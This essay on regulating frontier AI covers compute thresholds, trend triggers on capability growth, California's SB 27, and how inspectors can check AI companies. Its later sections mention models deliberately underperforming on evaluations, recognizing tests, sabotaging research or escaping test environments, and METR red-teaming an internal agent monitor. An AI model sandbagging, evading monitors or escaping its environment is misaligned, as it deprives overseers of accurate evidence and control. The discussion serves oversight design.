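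Developers can also improve a model's results by using more compute when it answers. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which works through a problem before answering and does better when given more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. The compute used to answer doesn't count as training compute, and it is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year.

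Much of the recent progress in OpenAI's models came after pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pre-training scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress came from later training and reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, and a compute threshold can count the compute used for it if the law defines training broadly enough.

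A broad definition of training compute also creates disputes. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute that another model used to write the training data, or work that engineers repeated after a run crashed. If a model keeps learning after release, its training may never end. A company near the threshold has an incentive to choose the answers that give the lowest total, and a regulator would have to audit its training records to challenge those choices.

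### The same line also covers too many models

Companies keep building larger models, so a fixed threshold also covers more of them each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many. It assumes that total AI compute grows about fourfold a year, allocates 30% to 40% of it to training released models, and divides that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecast for the cumulative number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

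| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the forecasting method to 2020 through 2023, the actual counts all fell within its 90% intervals, although these were wide. The forecast is somewhat low because their database leaves out obscure models. It could still overestimate the EU's workload, since some of the models will never be sold in Europe.

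By 2028, a threshold of 10^26 could cover about 80 models, many of them ordinary by then. It could also miss newer, smaller models that have all the capabilities legislators feared when they set the threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly, which would keep the workload manageable. AB 1 would lower California's to 10^25 to cover more of the efficient models.

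### A line relative to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that rises with the frontier. For example, a regulator could look up the largest existing model every three months and apply the rules to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with almost no growth, so a regulator could hire staff to handle them.

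The workload stays level because the rule keeps exempting models that it would once have covered. This makes sense if danger comes from being at the frontier, where abilities are new and nobody has prepared for them, but much less sense for a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, because that model is just as dangerous after a competitor trains a bigger one.

For a known danger, a relative line actually decays faster than a fixed one. The largest training runs have been growing by four to five times a year. If the compute needed for an ability also falls tenfold a year, the gap between the two widens about 45-fold annually. An ability that requires the largest run today would slip below a tenth of the largest run in

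1/log₁₀(45) ≈ 0.6 years,

or about seven months. A fixed line that started at the same place would last a year.

A developer also couldn't be sure of its own status without knowing the size of its rivals' training runs, which they keep secret. And the largest model may not be the most capable. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to a title listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI put more effort into post-training a smaller model.

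### Is it enough to select whom to examine?

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Kumar and Manning cite Heim and Koessler, who describe a threshold as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. Such a filter can be crude if a more accurate test follows. On this view, when a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer completes some paperwork and the regulator soon clears the model.

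The argument that a threshold is only a first filter is a good answer to the charge that it covers too many models. In the median forecast, about 40 new models cross 10^25 FLOP in 2027. A small office could read 40 notifications a year, though it could not carry out 40 reviews like those for a nuclear reactor. But the argument doesn't help with models below the threshold. As in medical screening, only the cases flagged by the first test get a second one, which can correct false alarms but not missed cases.

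Legislators should set the threshold low and attach only light duties to it, such as notifying the regulator and submitting basic test results. The regulator could use those results to decide which developers need a license, as the Seveso rules require a safety report only from larger sites. It would also need a power like the European Commission's to designate a model below the threshold, for example after outside researchers find a dangerous ability in it.

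### Covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law focus on the developer rather than the model. They compare banks with drug companies. Regulators can approve an individual drug because it stays the same afterward. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Frontier AI developers seem closer to banks in this respect.

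Some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It could run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. Or it could have one model that acts very capably on its own and another that knows about pathogens, and the risk would come from combining them. A law that covers the company can deal with all of these. The law also doesn't have to define when a retrained model becomes a new one, because the company can report important changes at regular intervals.

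Companies could try to stay below a spending threshold by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labor law already have tests for when to treat related companies as one, and that such tricks would be easy to notice with only a handful of firms at the frontier. They say they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to many developers that spend less, and suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

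A dollar threshold also becomes outdated, though they expect it to need fewer changes than a compute threshold. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that pace the company spends $1 billion about every nine days, although some of the money pays for serving customers rather than research. If smaller companies' budgets grow as quickly, a $1 billion threshold will eventually cover many that are far from the frontier. Covering too many companies is less dangerous than covering too few, and raising a dollar figure is simple.

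Licenses are probably better based on the company, since much of the risk comes from how a developer behaves between releases. This approach works best alongside a low compute threshold, so that an efficient newcomer has to notify the regulator even if it spends little. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such combinations well worth exploring.

### Who changes the number

If the threshold is in a statute, only legislators can change it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to act on them. This makes elected lawmakers accountable for who needs a license, which is an advantage when the duties are heavy. The disadvantage is that legislation is slow. AB 1's new threshold would not normally apply until more than two years after Newsom signed SB 53.

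An agency can change a threshold faster than a legislature can. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. The Act doesn't specify a formula for choosing the new number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favors this kind of power and suggests that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limit. Developers would lobby such a panel hard.

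Al Ramiah and colleagues propose adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. If a set of test scores took 10^26 FLOP last year and a new model matches them with 2 × 10^25, the threshold would fall fivefold. The formula would respond within weeks and leave little room for lobbying. But it depends on honest reporting of compute, and companies can train models to do well on known tests, which would lower the threshold too far. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the formula would need a large safety margin.

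A formula that lowers the threshold as training becomes more efficient could also lower it to an absurd level. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2026 would fall to 10^23 in 2029, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Renting enough chips for such a run cost well under $200,000 at 2025 prices, so the rule would cover university departments and small startups. Any automatic formula should have a floor that only the legislature can lower.

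## Can a measured trend decide when the rules tighten?

A regulator could also use a trend trigger, a rule that takes effect when the measured rate of AI improvement passes a limit. A company would have light duties while its models improved at the usual speed, but would face inspections or a halt if they suddenly improved much faster, even if nobody could yet say which ability was dangerous.

A trend trigger has five parts:

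- an indicator, the quantity that someone measures;
- a baseline, the rate of change that counts as normal;
- a window, the period over which the change has to last;
- a limit on how far the rate may rise above the baseline;
- a consequence that follows automatically.

Without the last part, officials can quote the figures in an argument, but a company is free to ignore them.

### Reactors, boreholes and banks

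A typical American pressurized-water reactor shuts down automatically if its power exceeds roughly 109% of the licensed maximum. Many also shut down if power rises suddenly, typically by about 5% of full power within about two seconds, because a control rod may have shot out of the core.

Research reactors often have a similar trip for startup, when power is low but can climb very quickly. Engineers describe the speed by the reactor's period, T, the time in which power grows about 2.7-fold. From a starting power P₀, the power after time t is

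P = P₀ × e^(t/T).

With a period of three seconds, a reactor's power climbs from 1% to 100% in about 14 seconds. A trip set on power level would act only at the end of that climb, while a trip set on the period can act near the start.

Rate trips sometimes shut down a reactor needlessly. Many Westinghouse reactors once tripped automatically when power fell too fast, a sign that a control rod had accidentally dropped into the core. Engineers later showed that the plants could usually withstand a dropped rod without tripping, and the NRC let owners remove the trip.

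Drilling regulators have less reliable warnings. Pumping water into rock can set off earthquakes, so several countries use "traffic light" rules. In Britain, a company fracturing shale for gas had to proceed with caution after an earthquake of magnitude 0, and stop pumping for at least 18 hours after one of 0.5, which is normally too weak to feel. The rule responds to single earthquakes rather than a trend, but like a trend trigger, it works only if small changes give enough warning of large ones.

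That assumption failed at Preston New Road in Lancashire. A magnitude 1.6 earthquake struck on 21 August 2019, and the operator, Cuadrilla, pumped for the last time on 23 August. A magnitude 2.1 earthquake followed on 24 August and a 2.9 on 26 August, nearly three days after the pumps stopped. The 2.9 earthquake moved the ground about 250 times as far as one at the red-light limit would have. In November the government suspended fracking in England, after its regulator concluded that nobody could reliably predict how large such earthquakes would be. A geothermal project near Helsinki stayed below its red-light limit of magnitude 2.1 in 2018. Its operators adjusted the pumping as readings came in, and the largest earthquake was 1.9.

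Banking has the closest thing to a true trend rule. The Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer in 2010 to make banks hold more capital during credit booms. The indicator is private credit as a percentage of GDP, and the baseline is that ratio's long-run trend. If credit is g percentage points above trend, the suggested buffer is

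2.5% × (g − 2) / 8

of a bank's risk-weighted assets, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 2.5%. A gap of 6 points gives 1.25%. Banks normally get up to a year to raise the money, but authorities can release the buffer immediately.

The formula is only a guide, and national authorities have often departed from it. The Federal Reserve left its buffer at zero for years. The Bank of England raised its buffer to 1% in 2018 even though British credit was far below trend. The boom before 2008 had pulled the trend up, so later borrowing looked low by comparison. An AI trigger could fail in the same way if a period of rapid progress became part of the baseline.

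### A fivefold rule for AI

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make the most complete proposal of this kind for AI in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They looked for a rule that the leading companies had already implicitly accepted, starting with the companies' published policies on automated AI R&D, which means using AI systems to do the research that produces the next AI systems.

| Policy | How much faster | For how long | Role of AI |
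|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Double the rate expected without significant help from AI | Two years' progress in one | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | "Several months" | The model causes the speed-up |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | Not stated | The company has used the model to speed up development |

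OpenAI's policy classifies this as "critical," the level at which the company promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's criterion covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects, so it can apply before the doubling has been measured.

Anterola and colleagues read "several months" as three. Three months at five times the normal rate produces 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at double the rate produces 24, so both are 12 months' worth more than usual. The OpenAI version requires that extra progress in less time, so reaching it takes more capable AI, and a company that accepts an earlier trigger should be willing to accept this one too. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a minimum rule for the whole industry, under which a model crosses the threshold if it makes progress at least five times faster than trend for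 at least three months.

Their indicator is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It remains useful as long as some of its benchmarks are still hard, and Epoch AI can add new ones. The main alternative was METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, but by May 2026 that test had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do.

To apply the rule, an auditor takes a company's newest frontier model and its most recent frontier model that is at least three months older. The rate of improvement is

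r = (newer score − older score) / (time between them),

and the model crosses the threshold if r is at least five times the baseline, r₀. The baseline comes from a fixed past period, either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. With a moving baseline, steady acceleration would keep raising the definition of normal and might never set off the rule, much as the credit boom did to Britain's trend.

Anterola and colleagues tried the rule on Anthropic's Mythos, using scores from the company's own version of the index. Mythos scored 161 in April 2026. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was only two months old, so the comparison was with Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 a total of 134 days earlier:

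r = (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year.

The baseline comes from two earlier Claude models, which were 16 points and 357 days apart, or about 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, so Mythos did not cross the threshold. If Mythos is measured against Opus 4.6, without the three-month requirement, the ratio is 3.29.

Mythos exceeded the factor of two in Anthropic's policy, although only over a little more than four months. Benchmark scores can't show whether it met the whole criterion, because that depends on how much of the gain came from AI doing the research.

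The paper acknowledges that its rule measures past progress. The gains in a new model come from work done before that model existed, so progress is likely to be faster still once the company starts using it. Results also depend on which benchmarks are in the index, how much computing power a model may use to answer, and what software the testers run it with. A company could also delay a release to make its rate look lower, so each model should ideally be dated from when the company's own staff first had it.

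The limit also seems too high for a rule meant to give warning. By the time it takes effect, the company has already made 15 months of progress in three months. The limit suits a last line of defense, like the 109% trip, but a licensing authority would want to know much earlier.

### How soon a change of pace becomes visible

A lower limit gives earlier warning but is harder to distinguish from noise. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. Suppose that a regulator tests a company's best model every month, and that each reading has an independent error of 3 points (an assumption for illustration). Fitting a straight line gives a slope with a standard error of

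3 / √(sum of squared distances of the test dates from their average).

Seven readings, at months 0 to 6, are 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 months from the average date. The squares of these distances add up to 28, and the square root is about 5.3 months, or 0.44 years. The standard error of the trend is therefore 3 points / 0.44 years ≈ 6.8 points a year. After six months, a doubled pace of 28 points a year would be only about two standard errors above the normal 14.

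| Time watched | Monthly readings | Standard error (points a year) | Doubled pace, in standard errors above normal | Fivefold pace, in standard errors above normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 16.1 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 7 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| 12 months | 13 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 21 |

This is why a fivefold rule can use a three-month window and a twofold rule can't. It is also a reason to be careful with the Mythos result, which depends on four scores. If each had an error of 3 points, the ratio of 2.66 would have a standard error of about 1.

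A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but misses more real increases in pace. Suppose the rule applies when the six-month slope is above 28 points a year. A company that keeps to the normal pace has about a 2% chance of triggering it by accident, but a company that has doubled its pace has only a 50% chance of triggering it. Lowering the limit to 21 points a year catches about 85% of real doublings but raises the false alarm rate to 15%. With five companies and two separate six-month tests a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then about 80%, compared with 18% for the higher limit.

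Monthly readings would also require access to unreleased models, because companies don't release a new frontier model every month. Companies want the models they sell to get good public scores, which discourages them from hiding what those models can do, but this incentive doesn't apply to models that only their own researchers use.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, warns that companies might try to make their models deliberately underperform on tests of AI research. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on such tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. They could also have AI systems search the company's research records for signs that it trained models to underperform. The group also suggests keeping some benchmarks private.

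### Federal bills that watch the pace or limit it

Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The bill would direct the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how well AI systems do AI research by themselves. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, adds that CAISI's pre-release tests would cover this ability and that CAISI could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work they complete without human review.

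The bill would provide an indicator and eventually a baseline, but it wouldn't set a limit or a consequence for exceeding one. Its data would still be very useful, because the share of research that AI does without review is closer to the cause of an acceleration than any benchmark score is, and it could start rising before the scores do. However, the sponsors describe these powers in the context of testing agreements between companies and the government, so the data might not cover a developer that doesn't sign one.

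The SAFE AI Act goes much further by letting CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. Such a limit is always in force, whereas a trend trigger applies only after the pace has changed. But a company doesn't know how good a model will be until after training, so it could break the limit by accident.

CAISI could deal with this by turning the growth limit into a waiting period. With a limit of 28 points a year, a company could not use a model that scores 14 points above its predecessor until six months after the predecessor. For a 7-point improvement, the wait would be three months. The company could still train and test the model, and an unexpectedly large jump would bring a longer delay instead of a fine.

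### SB 27's cap and delay

California's SB 27 would initially apply controls without measuring progress. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two that would begin on April 1, 2027, for developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The authors, from the AI Futures Project, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

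Under the compute cap, a developer could use at most a set percentage of its computing power for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.

Under a deployment lag, a developer could not use a frontier model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to substantially improve how it designs or trains other models, until a set time after it last changed the model's weights. In the meantime, it could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called this a "waiting period".

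The bill leaves both numbers blank. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services would review the limits every quarter, and that Senator Becker expects the bill to cover the five fastest-moving labs. From July 2027, the office could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum share of computing power for safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

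The lag is the better idea because its effect changes with the pace of progress, and nobody has to measure that pace. If models improve by 14 points a year, a nine-month lag makes researchers work with a model about 10 points behind the best. At five times that pace, the model would be more than 50 points behind. So the rule hinders a company little unless progress is fast. The AI Futures Project argues that people who doubt AI will soon improve itself should therefore have little reason to object. The public would also get models before a company used them for its own research, and models would become able to sabotage that research later than they otherwise would.

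A percentage cap has nearly the opposite pattern. It slows research immediately, but most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have the time later, when the risk is higher and better models could help with safety research. It suggested reserving 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, and adjusting these shares as a measure such as the ECI rose. Publication would discourage developers from relabeling ordinary research as safety work, since competitors could read the results. The two controls suit different stages, which is a good argument for using both.

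Lifland and colleagues object most strongly to the exemption for models under 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its research with a new model just below that line that might be better than the older, larger models the lag allows. How much this matters depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, a new model at 10^25 FLOP would match one trained with about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP nine months earlier, which is probably still well behind the largest models of that time. At fiftyfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would match a model trained with almost 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think progress is already fast enough to make the lag largely ineffective. That may be too pessimistic, but removing the exemption is still sensible because the bill already applies only to companies that spend heavily.

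They also worry that the bill will do too little and come too late. On their quite optimistic estimate, it might gain about a year. But the controls would begin in April 2027, and one of the group's forecasters puts the median date for an AI system better than any human AI researcher at May 2027. Even the April start is ambitious, because the law would need a two-thirds vote to take effect before January 2028.

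Enforcement would be weaker still at the beginning. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power, but independent verification would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Each developer could choose how to count its operations and which chips to assign to research, and would naturally choose whatever gave the lowest share. A startup could do research with a large developer's newest model, without any lag, and the results might get back to that developer. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, or a percentage of worldwide revenue if that is more, but the bill leaves that percentage blank as well. A company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing power might accept a fine of $1 million a day in order to move faster.

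### What two economic models add

In two papers, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates what rules like these could achieve. The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements, so the results show how the rules would interact if those judgments are right, but can't forecast what will happen.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one company's progress from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Computing power doubles every six months. The company normally puts half of it into making models more capable and 5% into safety.

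The regulator makes two promises. The risk in any month must stay below a ceiling of roughly 1%, and no stage of development may come more than 12 months late, in case a foreign rival overtakes. Without any safety research, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it nearly six times. Even if all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The company has at most 30 months, 18 plus the 12 months of delay allowed. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as this calculation assumes, and nobody has measured that productivity.

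Gan finds a policy that comes fairly close to this minimum. The company does safety research first and then follows its original development path. After a year's delay it has four times as much computing power, so it can match the original pace with an eighth of the total instead of half. If the rest goes to safety, the risk falls to 8%. Customers would get no service for the first two years, and overall they would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is as productive as in the model's central case, a delay of 7.5 months is enough and the loss is about 4%.

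The model also shows a problem with waiting for a trend. On the full-speed path, the company takes about 15 months to get halfway between the milestones and only three more to finish, and three quarters of the risk falls in those last three months. Progress then averages five times the earlier rate, so a rule that used the first 15 months as its baseline and required three months of fivefold progress would take effect just as the most capable AI arrived. An earlier baseline, such as 2024, would probably trigger the rule sooner, and the model's scale isn't the ECI, but the example is still a good reason to choose a limit well below five.

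*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country six months behind the leader. Most of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader, so it would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If both countries pause, their computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time the rival would need to catch up if it secretly restarted. After two years, that time falls from 12 months to less than six. In the main example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost makes agreement impossible from the start.

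In this second paper's model, if the rival keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling or a lag on research models lowers the leading country's own risk but raises the world's, which is a warning for California. Both rules slow the leader late in development, when models are very capable and the rival can catch up. Requiring minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly. The model assumes that the rival's safety research is half as productive as the leader's, which makes the rival's progress look more dangerous, but the result still supports combining the lag with a compute cap.

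### Did AI speed up in 2026?

A trend trigger in force during 2026 would have given different answers depending on the indicator and the company.

The strongest evidence of acceleration is that the prediction error of OpenAI's models after pre-training was falling about seven times faster than before 2026, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR. The fivefold rule would have applied if it had used this indicator. But error falling seven times faster need not mean that capability is growing seven times faster, because GPT-4o and the much more capable o3 had nearly the same error.

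By contrast, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

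Epoch AI's brief of November 11 gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on the public index, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra about two months earlier, and noted that this beat the earlier trend. Five points in two months is about twice the usual pace, but each score has an error of 3 points, so the gain is not much larger than chance could produce.

These findings can all be true. OpenAI may have sped up while Google DeepMind did not, and an improvement in pre-training may take months to appear in finished models. The delay in publication is more troubling for regulators. OpenAI published its record only in late November, after the error had been falling faster for most of the year. A rule that relied on published data would have taken effect many months late, whatever window it used to measure the trend.

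The cause is even less clear than the speed. OpenAI's gains may come partly from larger training runs. At Google DeepMind, the explanation changed within weeks. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu as calling AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the company's recent progress. If a law applied only when automation caused the acceleration, as Anthropic's policy does, the regulator would have to argue with each company about its research methods while the models kept improving.

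Anterola and colleagues suggest ways to investigate the cause, such as checking whether scores on AI research tasks have jumped and whether the company has started using more computing power. But they also argue that faster progress deserves a response whatever the cause, because defenses against cyberattacks or biological weapons would have less time to catch up. The speed of progress, rather than its cause, should decide whether a legal rule applies. The company could then present evidence about the cause when it asks for the restrictions to end.

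### What should follow automatically

How strict the response should be depends on how often the alarm will be false. A limit of 1.5 times the normal pace, or 21 points a year in the earlier example, would produce a false alarm in most years, so exceeding it should trigger only measures that a careful company can easily manage. The regulator could test the company's unreleased models every two weeks instead of every month and check how much of the company's research AI now does. If the error in each reading stayed at 3 points and remained independent of the others, taking 13 readings instead of seven over six months would reduce the standard error of the slope from 6.8 to about 5.3 points a year.

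A doubled pace that lasted six months, or a much larger jump over three months, would justify a hold point. The company would have to stop using its newest model for AI research until the regulator allowed it to resume, but could keep selling the model and using it for safety work. Some of these halts would still be mistakes. They would delay the company's research but, unlike the export controls in June, would not cut off its customers.

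A reactor shuts down automatically if its power is too high or rises too fast, and an AI license should likewise have triggers for both the level of ability and its rate of improvement. A company that improved at a steady pace could reach a dangerous ability without setting off a trend trigger. Once triggered, the stricter duties should apply immediately and end only after several months of normal readings, because a single low score could result from noise, a delayed release or a model that had recognized the test. The banking rule's timing is therefore unsuitable for AI, since it gives banks up to a year before a stricter requirement applies but relaxes the requirement at once.

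## Can inspectors check a company that knows more than they do?

Trend triggers, shutdown drills and safety cases all depend on outsiders being able to check what a company reports. But the company employs most of the people who understand its models, and it controls the logs and every copy of an unreleased model. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) accept that companies hold much of the relevant expertise. California's SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards and relies on public bodies to verify what they disclose. How well this works depends on what the inspector has to do.

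### Records, tests and arguments

Checking a record or a measurement takes access more than expertise. An inspector can compare a company's list of chips with its electricity bills, time a shutdown drill, or ask for the approval forms for a random sample of training jobs. Small samples are surprisingly powerful. If one job in 20 lacks an approval, a random sample of n jobs includes at least one of them with probability

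1 − 0.95^n,

which passes 95% when n is 59, whether the company ran a thousand jobs or a million. The inspector does need a complete list of jobs to sample from, which a company that hides work would not provide.

To repeat a test, the inspector needs the model, often in a version without its usual safeguards, along with similar supporting software, enough chips, and people who know how to get the best performance out of it. Good results can also give limited assurance. Suppose a model tries n times to break out of a test environment and always fails. If its true chance of success is p per attempt, the probability of n failures is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 300 failures leave open a success rate of up to 1%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million failures. Even then, the result would hold only for similar attempts,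 and only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

To judge a safety argument, an inspector has to understand the hazard well enough to tell whether the company has considered every important way the model could fail, and whether its tests would have caught those failures. Checking that the company reported its numbers correctly is not enough, because it may have measured the wrong things.

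| Task | Example at an AI company | What the inspector needs | Can an outsider do it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check records and measurements | Time from a forbidden action to the model's last output | Access to logs, premises and staff | Yes, if the company allows it |
| Repeat a test | Whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon | The model without safeguards, chips, skilled testers | Partly; a few organizations do so by agreement |
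| Judge a safety argument | Whether a model could sabotage research without anyone noticing | Knowledge of how such models fail | Only in part, and sometimes the company can't either |

### What outside reviewers have found

Two reviews of Anthropic in early 2026 by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, show the difference between testing a company's systems and judging its arguments. In the first, a METR researcher with access that no customer gets spent three weeks attacking parts of the system that monitors AI agents working inside the company. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic then fixed some of them. In the second, METR reviewed Anthropic's written argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. One of its concerns was that the model might have recognized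 some of the tests.

The successful attack METR found is stronger evidence than its agreement that a model was safe enough. Anthropic could reproduce the attack for itself, so nobody had to take METR's word for it, and METR didn't need to know more than Anthropic to find a weakness. METR and Redwood Research likewise found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system after the September pause. But METR's agreement that the model was safe enough relied largely on what Anthropic had told it about the model's training and testing.

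Both companies let the reviewers in voluntarily and could refuse next time. A license could give inspectors a legal right to this access, which would help most with checking records and trying to break safeguards, two tasks where outsiders are already useful.

### Living next to the reactor

The NRC's resident inspectors have desks at the power plants they inspect. A new inspector typically trains for up to two years, partly on control-room simulators in Chattanooga, Tennessee, and must pass an oral examination. Residents may not own shares in nuclear companies, and they normally move to another plant within seven years, before they become too attached to the people they inspect.

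The plant must give inspectors a rent-free office and the same immediate access as its own employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. An AI license could copy these rules almost word for word, but give inspectors accounts on the company's computers instead of gate badges.

The NRC pays the inspectors and recovers most of its budget through fees. A power reactor's owner pays more than $5 million a year, so the industry finances its own inspection. But a company can't choose its inspector or withhold the fee after a bad report.

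Even so, on-site inspectors can miss major damage. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimeter thick held back the high-pressure cooling water. The hole had grown for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2004 that the inspectors had known of warning signs, such as boric acid and rust clogging air filters, but had not recognized what these meant. The NRC had not trained them to treat this kind of corrosion as urgent, and the company had given the agency incomplete and misleading information.

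Davis-Besse is a warning for AI because nuclear engineers already understood boric acid corrosion, and the clue was a clogged filter that anyone could see. An evaluator at an AI company may see similar clues every day, perhaps an agent that keeps retrying a blocked command, without a manual that explains which ones matter.

Regulators learn from tips as well as from resident inspectors. In 1987 a tip alerted the NRC to the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom, although it had resident inspectors there. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says that AB 1 would strengthen protections for whistleblowers and place evaluators inside companies. The two measures work well together, since a worried employee could talk to an evaluator on site.

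### When the company's staff do the checking

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff.

Boeing's 737 MAX had a new automatic system, MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor showed it was pointing up too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. In 2016 Boeing changed the design so that MCAS could move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at once instead of 0.6. The U.S. Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA engineers didn't know about the change. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

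The FAA had delegated more of the work to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the inspector general. An international team of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA's staff knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. A House committee also found that 39% of the employees doing the delegated work who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey said they had experienced undue pressure.

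In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the employees whom a manufacturer chooses and to review new and critical design features itself until it understands them well enough. Congress also barred managers from interfering with those employees' work.

The FAA's engineers could have understood MCAS, but they didn't look closely because Boeing had presented it as a minor feature. A regulator that delegates therefore still needs enough knowledge to decide which parts it can safely leave to others. This matters for AI because developers already run most of the tests on their own models, and AB 1 would build on this by having them assess each model before using it internally. An evaluator who uses a company's own AI model to search the company's logs is also delegating, and that model may have the same faults the evaluator is looking for.

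### A leaking drain and an interested regulator

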